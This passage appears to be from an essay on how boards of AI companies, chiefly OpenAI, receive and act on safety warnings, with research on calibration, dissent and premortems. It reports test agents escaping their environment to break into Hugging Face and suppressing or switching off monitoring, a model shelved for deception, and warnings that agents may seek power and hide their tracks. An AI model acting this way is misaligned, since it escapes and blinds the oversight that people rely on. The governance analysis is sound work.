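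The complaint about safety processes is more serious. *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, gives a specific example. In late 2022, Altman told directors that a safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner was able to check this with a single request for the paperwork, which showed that the safety board had approved only one. This is a press account of a private meeting, and Altman may have made an honest mistake.

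OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the firm found that trust had broken down and that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety had not led to the decision. This is compatible with Toner's account, because directors can stop trusting what a chief executive tells them without believing that any product is dangerous. OpenAI didn't publish the full review, so outsiders can't tell how WilmerHale judged her examples.

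### Sutskever's memo

Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, testified in October 2025 about how the board got much of its information about Altman. His testimony was for a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission.

Sutskever said the independent directors had asked him for a memo, and he wrote a 52-page one. He sent it only to Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, in a self-deleting e-mail, because he was afraid it would leak. He left out Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever conceded that he hadn't checked some of the claims with the people involved. He said he had since learned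 how important first-hand knowledge is.

Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive tells a friendly board more. Sutskever's testimony suggests that other executives may tell a friendly board less, at least about the chief executive, a drawback the model leaves out.

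The memo is the closest thing in OpenAI's known history to an alarming board paper. It put its main message first, and the directors acted within weeks. However, they relied heavily on one executive's material, and Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The effect of the strong wording is hard to judge. The directors asked for the memo because they already had doubts, so a milder version might have led to the same vote.

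The jury in Musk's lawsuit rejected his claims because he had filed them too late, according to the news site ArcaMax, so the case did not settle whether Altman had misled the board.

### What the safety committee is known to have done

OpenAI's directors created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. OpenAI (2024) named four members, including Altman, so the chief executive was helping to oversee the safety of his own company's products. The members had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Altman left the committee that September, when Kolter became its chair and OpenAI announced that the committee could delay releases. Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, questioned the committee's independence because its members also sat on OpenAI's main board.

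Little about the committee's work is public. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the SSC and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model and would keep receiving reports on later models, including on how they behaved after release. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement what the committee had concluded or whether it had asked for any changes. In an interview published by Fortune in 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or altered a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

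Confidentiality may help the committee, since staff can speak more freely if their doubts won't appear in a newspaper. But outsiders also can't tell whether the committee regularly obtains extra safeguards or approves everything.

California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025. Kolter doesn't sit on the for-profit company's board, but he is allowed to attend its meetings and see the safety information it receives. His committee therefore has a source of information besides the briefings that company leaders prepare for it.

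### Warnings before the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The incident involved about 700 agents over two and a half days, according to the state's figures reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

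The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes e-mails in which two employees warned top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time, according to a passage of the article reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The employees said that no new protections followed.

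*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises other signs that OpenAI's own investigation found. About seven weeks before the break-in, an internal team noticed agents going online without permission and using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same message board, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

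After the break-in, OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the board's SSC would oversee a review with outside advisers. OpenAI had accepted that its new security controls would slow research, and wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on the controls and their impact.

| When, in 2026 | Information | Who is known to have had it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Tests lack proper monitoring | Top executives | E-mails seen by The New York Times |
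| Late May | Agents go online without permission | An internal team | Company report, via Sabin |
| 27 June | Alert about agents' message board | Staff on call | Company report, via Sabin |
| From July | New controls and their impact | The SSC | Announcement by OpenAI |

No published source seems to show that anyone told the SSC or the full board about the three earlier warnings, or that the directors were unaware of them. OpenAI's report on the break-in doesn't mention any briefing of directors beforehand, but it is about what the agents did, so the omission is only weak evidence that no briefing took place.

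Either answer is plausible. The SSC was supposed to have regular contact with the safety and security teams, and someone could have raised the problem there. But staff who decide that an alert doesn't justify stopping a test have little reason to send it to a board, and executives who have just told two employees that the schedule comes first have even less. California's SB 53 requires the company to tell directors what employees disclose through its anonymous channel, but it doesn't cover an ordinary e-mail to an executive.

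The remedy depends on whether directors heard the warnings. If they did and let the tests continue, OpenAI needs directors who ask harder questions. If they didn't, better directors would have made no difference, and the company needs a rule about what must reach the committee.

Such a rule would have to be selective. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behaviour by AI agents. Reading 20,000 of them at one minute each would take the SSC about 333 hours. A rule requiring staff to report any case where an agent reaches the internet without permission would give directors far less to read, and would have covered what the internal team saw in May.

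### Reorganisation, delays and worried staff

OpenAI reorganised some of its safety work soon after the break-in. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) repeated the claim in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, but added that OpenAI insists the team still exists. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

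For the board, the team's name matters less than whether someone combines the risks. Suppose the people responsible for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement each report a 0.7% chance that a new model will cause a disaster costing $20 billion. If the decision threshold is 1%, none of the three reports justifies a delay. But if the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.993³, or about 2.1%, which is above the threshold. Jain is in a position to combine the figures, so the arrangement could work well, but it would also make the board more dependent on one person's summary.

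In August OpenAI began to rewrite its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching the most serious danger levels the framework described. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had also paused some training and was keeping its largest planned run of one kind on hold. Silicon Valley Bank also rewrote its interest-rate limit just as it was reaching it. The comparison is less damning because OpenAI described its changes as a tightening and the pauses were presumably expensive.

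The next month the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which showed more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised. The precaution was costly, but it doesn't show that the SSC used its power, because OpenAI's leaders can delay a model themselves, and Jain explained the decision in public. The committee may have ordered the delay, agreed to it or only heard about it.

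Many employees apparently wanted more caution still. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, an Axios report of 24 November 2026, describes staff at both companies who doubted that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. Some wanted training to stop, while others thought the problems were fixable. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. "Many employees" could mean 5% of the staff or 60%, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. A director could find out how many employees share these concerns by arranging an anonymous survey, with the results sent straight to the SSC.

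### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, and the SSC is part of the Foundation's board. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and ignored warning signs. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

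OpenAI disputes these allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson said that the state seemed to be singling out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident.

Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control over agents during tests but had told the public about only 27. The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as different definitions of an incident. This allegation is the most useful one for understanding the board, but nobody outside the company knows which figure the directors had. If they had 27, they knew about as little about the incidents as the public did.

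Bonta accuses "the company" of knowingly testing a dangerous product, in a statement quoted in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* (Farrell, 2026). A company can know something in this sense when only a few engineers do. The private suit that Lotz describes, by a public interest law group, is a little more precise. It alleges that "employees or officers" caused the break-in knowingly or through wilful blindness, but it is still unclear what the directors knew.

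Boone also describes a problem that neither honest managers nor attentive directors could solve alone. The SSC gets its information from managers, who depend on monitoring, and in October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A report of "no incidents this quarter" is reassuring only if the monitoring worked, so the committee needs to be told when it didn't.

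### Christiano's 4%

According to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano joined its board and the SSC in September, between the break-in and the lawsuit, and is a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board. He had already published an estimate of how likely catastrophe was. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. In his government role, he will stay out of OpenAI matters and model evaluations, but this doesn't limit his work on the committee.

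Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warns of a "meaningful risk" that AI will soon escape human control permanently. He argues that AI may take over AI research within several months to several years, and that capabilities could then grow extremely fast. He adds that companies train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to seek power and cover their tracks. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

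In a footnote, Christiano puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He adds that the figures reflect his subjective beliefs and roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he has no model that produces precise or stable estimates. The figures imply that he expects the annual risk to grow. At a constant 4% a year, the total risk over three years would be only 11.5%. For the total to reach 15%, the annual risk must average about 6% over the second and third years.

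It is tempting to compare 4% with the 1% threshold from the invented release decision and conclude that OpenAI should delay its next model. This would be a mistake, because the 1% came from one model and a $20 billion loss to one company. Christiano's figure covers loss of control anywhere in the industry. To use it in the threshold formula, the committee has to treat r as the share of that whole risk that its own precaution would remove. The precaution is worthwhile if

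r > C/(pL)

The table gives the smallest r that would justify a precaution costing $200 million. The largest loss is the earlier figure for human extinction.

| Loss the committee counts | With a risk of 4% (one year) | With a risk of 15% (three years) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 25% | 6.7% |
| $2 trillion | 0.25% | 0.067% |
| $80 quadrillion | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 60 million |

Replacing 4% with 15% lowers the requirement by a factor of less than four, while changing the loss from the company's own $20 billion to everyone's lives lowers it by a factor of four million. So the directors' choice of which losses to count probably matters more than whether Christiano's 4% should be 2% or 8%.

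Directors would do better to ask how much a precaution reduces risk after subtracting any risk it adds by helping a less careful rival. Christiano believes that companies can do a lot on their own, including slowing development where necessary, but that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take national and international coordination. He doesn't estimate how much any particular measure would help.

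The committee can still compare precautions without deciding whether the 4% figure is right. Suppose better monitoring costs $50 million and removes 0.1% of the risk, while a delay costs $200 million and removes 0.2%. Monitoring removes twice as much risk per dollar, whether the total risk is 4% or 0.04%. Christiano's estimate matters when the committee decides how much to spend in total.

A year without a catastrophe would favour an estimate of 0.1% over Christiano's 4% by only 1.04 to 1 (0.999 divided by 0.96), so other directors can learn more by asking him which test results would change his estimate. He can ask the company's managers similar questions, and his technical knowledge should make it harder for them to answer vaguely.

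The statement is better risk reporting than most. It gives a number, a period and the kind of evidence behind them, and the warning that "most people could die" follows from an argument that readers can dispute. But Christiano gives no range around the 4%, and the number is in a footnote, so readers who stopped at "meaningful risk" could have imagined 1% or 30%.

### Framing, alarm and tedium at one company

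Nobody outside OpenAI can compare two versions of an SSC paper or count the pages of one, so there is almost no evidence about how tedious the papers are. The tens of thousands of possible incidents across the industry would give managers enough detail to overwhelm a committee, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI's managers have done this.

Alarmed warnings have had mixed results. Sutskever's harsh memo preceded Altman's dismissal, while the warnings from two employees changed nothing, if their account is right. The recipients, more than the tone, may explain the difference. Sutskever wrote to people who had asked for his views and had the power to act on them, whereas the employees wrote to executives with a release date to meet. These are only two cases, and outsiders learned of both because a crisis followed. If an employee's calm note had persuaded the Safety and Security Committee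 to stop a dangerous test in April 2026, outsiders would probably not know about it.

The evidence on framing is somewhat better, but it concerns labels that people applied before any board paper existed. Someone thought of ChatGPT as a research project, and someone on call in June decided that an alert didn't justify stopping a test. Both judgements were defensible at the time, but they determined, or could have determined, whether directors heard anything at all. Better wording in board papers would not have changed that. The SSC's papers from May and June 2026 would show whether the second judgement kept the warning from the committee, and California's lawyers can ask for them.

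## Tests of ways to report better

Companies could improve risk reporting to boards by training the people who make estimates, bringing disagreement into meetings, shortening board papers, or giving directors sources of information that managers don't control. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, but rarely on directors.

### Training people to judge probabilities

The largest test of brief calibration training used national security officials. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed surveys of 1,894 officials at four military colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States. The officials came from more than 40 countries, and about a quarter were civilians. For each of 30 to 40 statements, they estimated the chance that it was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

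The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25. They did have some knowledge, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit.

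Friedman had 689 randomly chosen officials begin by spending about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. They read that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Their Brier scores averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who didn't read the text, an improvement of about 6%. Nearly all of the gain came from greater caution. Even the officials who read the text did worse than someone who always says 50%.

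The surveys also tested the wording of questions. For example, some officials estimated the chance that the terrorist group ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two average answers should add up to 100%, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 questions, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 of them. People may find it easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false.

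A board that asks only how likely the safeguards are to hold may get a more comforting answer than one that asks how likely they are to fail. The board could ask half of the safety team the first question and the other half the second, then scale the average answers so that they add up to 100%. If the averages are 80% for holding and 30% for failing, they add up to 110%, so dividing each by 1.1 gives about 73% and 27%.

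Friedman advises officials to treat an outcome that seems unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10%. This suits the survey questions, because statements that officials gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. But it would be bad advice for rare disasters, where a safety team that raised its estimate from 1.5% towards 40% would cause alarm without any new evidence.

Nobody knows whether the gain from two minutes of training lasts, because each official took only one survey. The gain from longer training has lasted for months. In the US forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015, some volunteers got up to an hour of training and then made forecasts for a season of about nine months. They scored 6 to 12% better than untrained volunteers, depending on the year, and were still ahead at the end of each season. The technique most closely linked to accuracy was to start from how often similar events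 had happened, but this is impossible for a speculative risk.

Training can also make people too cautious. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course. When the analysts gave ranges they were 90% sure contained a city's population, the ranges were much too narrow before the course and better after it. When they judged which of two cities was larger, they were underconfident before the course and more so after it. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident, without making them better at knowing when they were right. Most of the analysts took the second test within five days of the course, so this study doesn't show a lasting effect either.

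Analysts may also be less overconfident in their daily work than in surveys. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked more than 1,500 forecasts from about six years of real intelligence reports and found that they were well calibrated and tended towards underconfidence. An AI company should therefore find out whether its staff tend to be overconfident or underconfident before it trains them. It could record their forecasts of events that will be settled within months, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard, and compare them with the outcomes.

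### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Better estimates still leave directors poorly informed if the board paper hides disagreement among the people who made them. A common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan whatever they personally think. This seems better than nothing. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, note that groups with a devil's advocate had outperformed groups that relied on expert advice without any conflict. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that a devil's advocate improved the decisions of teams whose members each had a different piece of the relevant information, but also led to more personal conflict.

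People who sincerely disagree are more useful than devil's advocates. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose own view nobody knew. Groups with the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the devil's advocates. In an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate had mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view.

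*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports similar results for 201 employees and managers, who resemble directors more than students do. They worked in groups of three and could look for more information before deciding. Groups tended to seek information that supported the option they already favoured. Having a member who really preferred another option reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

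Disagreement can help a group even if nobody starts with the right answer. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision. Each group could identify the best of four candidates only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong choice hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members began with different choices found the best candidate more often, even when all of those choices were wrong.

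A devil's advocate may still be worth adding to a divided group. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups made a series of decisions about how to split money between two options. Groups that disagreed from the start and also used a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep backing a losing option. Training groups to discuss things better looks less promising. *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) found that its training exercises got groups to discuss more information but did not improve their decisions.

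A board can find people who already disagree, since it can't order a manager to disagree sincerely. Before a release meeting, the company could collect private risk estimates from everyone who worked on the tests, and the board could hear from the people who gave the highest and lowest. Suppose that 19 engineers put the risk at 1% and one puts it at 8%. The average is 1.35%, and a director who sees only the average won't learn that one engineer thinks the risk is much higher. That engineer may be wrong, and unlike the hiring exercise, a release decision has no known right answer to check against.

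### Imagining the failure in advance

In a premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, the leader tells a team to imagine that its plan has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down possible reasons before the group discusses them. Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic evidence thin and corrects Klein's popular claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. In the 1989 experiment Klein cited, people listed about 30% more reasons, but the researchers didn't check whether the reasons were any good.

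The experiment most relevant to speculative risks involved 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. As Collins describes it, teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. The scenario came from a real project that had missed a potentially catastrophic problem. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that did a premortem found more risks that experts considered both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the problem the real project had missed. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on premortems, argues that analysing past data isn't enough to identify unprecedented risks. Many AI risks are unprecedented, though torpedo engineers know far more about how torpedoes fail than anyone knows about how future AI might fail.

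Premortems also make people less confident in a plan. In another experiment that Collins describes, 178 students evaluated a plan for a flu lockdown, and a premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's pros and cons. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop among students who assessed a response to a security breach, and no clear difference between those who worked alone and those who worked in groups. Directors could therefore save time by writing down the reasons a plan might fail before they meet.

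It is less clear that premortems change what people do. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) summarises four experiments in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved word puzzles. Premortems made people less overconfident, but also more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. People who did a premortem did no more than other participants to improve their results. Managers doing a premortem on an AI release might likewise blame a skilled hacker and overlook their own decision to shorten the tests. In a more encouraging field trial with 52 US Army cadets, teams committed fewer fouls in their exercises when they used a premortem, and took no longer.

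Companies may also worry about who will read the results. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) used premortems in government "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record", partly because a leak could undermine support for a strategy. An AI company's lawyers might be equally nervous about a list of ways its model could kill people. But directors rely on minutes to show that they discussed a danger, so having no record could hurt them in a Caremark case.

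### Shorter papers

Some of the best evidence for short formats comes from drug advertising. In two randomised trials published in 2009, the US physicians Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch showed people real advertisements for prescription drugs. Some people got the usual page of small print with each advertisement. Others got a "drug facts box", a table comparing outcomes for people who did and didn't take the drug. When asked to choose between two heartburn drugs, 68% of those who saw the box picked the more effective one, compared with 31% of those who saw the small print.

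The box was shorter, but it also put numbers for both options side by side, so the trials can't show how much the length mattered. A board paper could do the same for releasing a model and delaying it. However, drug makers can take their numbers from clinical trials, whereas an AI company would have to estimate many of its own.

A clearer summary may not change how a board votes, since redesigned risk matrices improved people's understanding but not their choices. The board still needs the full document behind it, so that someone can catch mistakes like the wrong risk rating in Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.

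### Sources that managers don't control

No format helps if the warning never reaches the board, as happened at Blue Bell and Boeing. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes that AI companies set up a team to check whether their risk management works. The team would be independent of senior managers and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. It could check, for example, whether staff passed on the alerts and ran the tests the company had promised. Schuett also suggests that whistleblowers could take their concerns to the team.

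Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers practical choices such as how much technical information auditors need, how often they should audit without causing too much friction, and whether to use outsiders, who are more independent but make secrets harder to protect. Nobody seems to have tested these proposals at an AI company.

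In 2002, internal auditors at the American telephone company WorldCom, led by Cynthia Cooper, found that managers had disguised about $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments. The finance chief asked Cooper to postpone the audit. She went to the head of the board's audit committee, and the company disclosed the fraud within weeks. This is only one case, and Cooper could point to accounting rules that the managers had broken, whereas an auditor who thinks a company's test for deceptive AI is too weak has no comparable rules to cite.

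Outside evaluators depend less on the company's managers, but they often need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary of its own tests. A board can avoid these limits by hiring the evaluator directly and reading the unedited report. Outside checks can still fail to inform a board, as they did at Blue Bell.

Whistleblower lines bypass managers more directly. But the quarterly reports that California's SB 53 requires are too slow for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within weeks of the June alert, so a quarterly report could have arrived after the attack. An AI company could send urgent disclosures to a director the same day.

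Having several channels helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a serious warning has a 50% chance of reaching the board through managers, 40% through internal audit and 20% through a whistleblower. If these chances are independent, the chance that it arrives by at least one route is

1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 76%

But if the company's monitoring misses half of all serious incidents, nobody can report those, and the chance that the board hears about an incident falls to 38%.

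### Triggers fixed in advance

A board can also decide before a test how it will respond to the result. Suppose it agrees in March to delay any model that completes more than 10 of 100 simulated cyberattacks, and in June a model completes 12. A manager can still say that the model failed 88% of the time, but the board chose its response before anyone could frame the result. Setting the limit in advance also protects safety staff who are afraid of raising a false alarm, because they only have to report the number.

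The road-salting experiment offers some indirect support. Players who got the best advice but could ignore it would have cut their average expected cost by 12% by always following it. However, the computer's probabilities were reliable, and the players faced the same kind of decision 60 times. An AI test may measure the wrong thing, and then a board that has promised to follow it will make the wrong decision.

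Companies can also rewrite a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. Suppose that after the June test, managers find that 10 of the 100 tasks were badly designed, and that the model had completed five of these. Without them, the model scores 7 out of 90, or 7.8%, so the model passes. The tasks may have been bad, but nobody would have looked so hard for faults if the model had completed only nine.

Anthropic's policy called for stronger security once a model might help people make weapons such as biological ones. In May 2025, about a week before announcing that it had put those protections in place, the company narrowed the requirement. The protections no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to systems that process the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Stopping such employees is very hard, so the change may have been realistic. But the timing makes it difficult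 for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic was correcting a flawed requirement or avoiding one it would struggle to meet.

A board shouldn't forbid all changes, because then it would be stuck with bad tests. It can require that a change apply only to later models, or that the current model pass both the old and new versions. Either rule would delay the model in the example, which would fail the old version. Such rules will sometimes delay a safe model because of a few bad questions, but they make the trigger hard to manipulate.

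### A specimen report

A report on the hypothetical release with a 1.5% chance of a $20 billion attack can also fit on one page. The last column of the table shows which parts of the page are supported by experiments and which rest on judgement.

| Part | Text of the board paper | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Choose between releasing the model now, releasing it only to vetted customers for three months, and delaying it for three months. Management recommends vetted customers first. | Judgement |
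| Estimate | If we release now, there is a 1.5% chance (range 0.5% to 4%) of a criminal attack that costs us $20 billion, and a 98.5% chance of no such attack. | Experiments for using numbers; judgement for giving both figures |
| Basis | The model completed 9 of 100 simulated attacks. No attack on this scale has happened, so the estimate is partly guesswork. | Experiments, but weak |
| Disagreement | The head of cyber testing says 4%, because testers had only two weeks. The head of product says 0.5%. Both will attend. | Experiments |
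| What would change the estimate | Outside evaluators report in six weeks. More than 20 completed attacks would raise our estimate to 4%, and fewer than five would lower it to 0.5%. | Experiments |
| Trigger | If the evaluators report more than 20, we will withdraw the model without another vote. | Judgement, with indirect support |
| Cost of delay | A delay costs $200 million, and starting with vetted customers costs $60 million. The attached table compares the options. | Judgement; drug trials support the side-by-side format |
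| Losses to others | An attack could cost other people $2 trillion, which the attached table leaves out. If the board counts it, delay is the best option across our whole range. | Judgement |
| Unfinished work | We have tested the model only in English. | Judgement, after the Nimrod inquiry |

The experimental support for "Basis", "Disagreement" and "What would change the estimate" comes mainly from Friedman and Zeckhauser. Officials in their experiments used all three kinds of information, though the result was weakest for "Basis". The research on sincere dissent also supports inviting both managers to the meeting.

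The attached table gives the expected cost of each option in millions of dollars, assuming that starting with vetted customers removes 40% of the risk. The last two columns reflect the engineers' disagreement about how much of the risk a delay would remove.

| Chance of attack | Release now | Vetted customers first | Delay removes 50% | Delay removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 120 | 250 | 210 |
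| 1.5% | 300 | 240 | 350 | 230 |
| 4% | 800 | 540 | 600 | 280 |

Each figure is the cost of the precaution plus the expected loss that remains. For a release to vetted customers at a 1.5% chance, that is 60 + 0.6 × 0.015 × 20,000, or $240 million. This is $60 million better than releasing the model at once, but $10 million worse than a delay that removes 90% of the risk. Directors who accept the 1.5% should therefore ask the engineers what they would fix in three months, and decide whether to count the $2 trillion.

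Nobody has tested the page as a whole. A researcher could give the page to half of a group of experienced directors and the 140-page version to the rest, then ask each director how likely an attack is, how sure they are and how they would vote.
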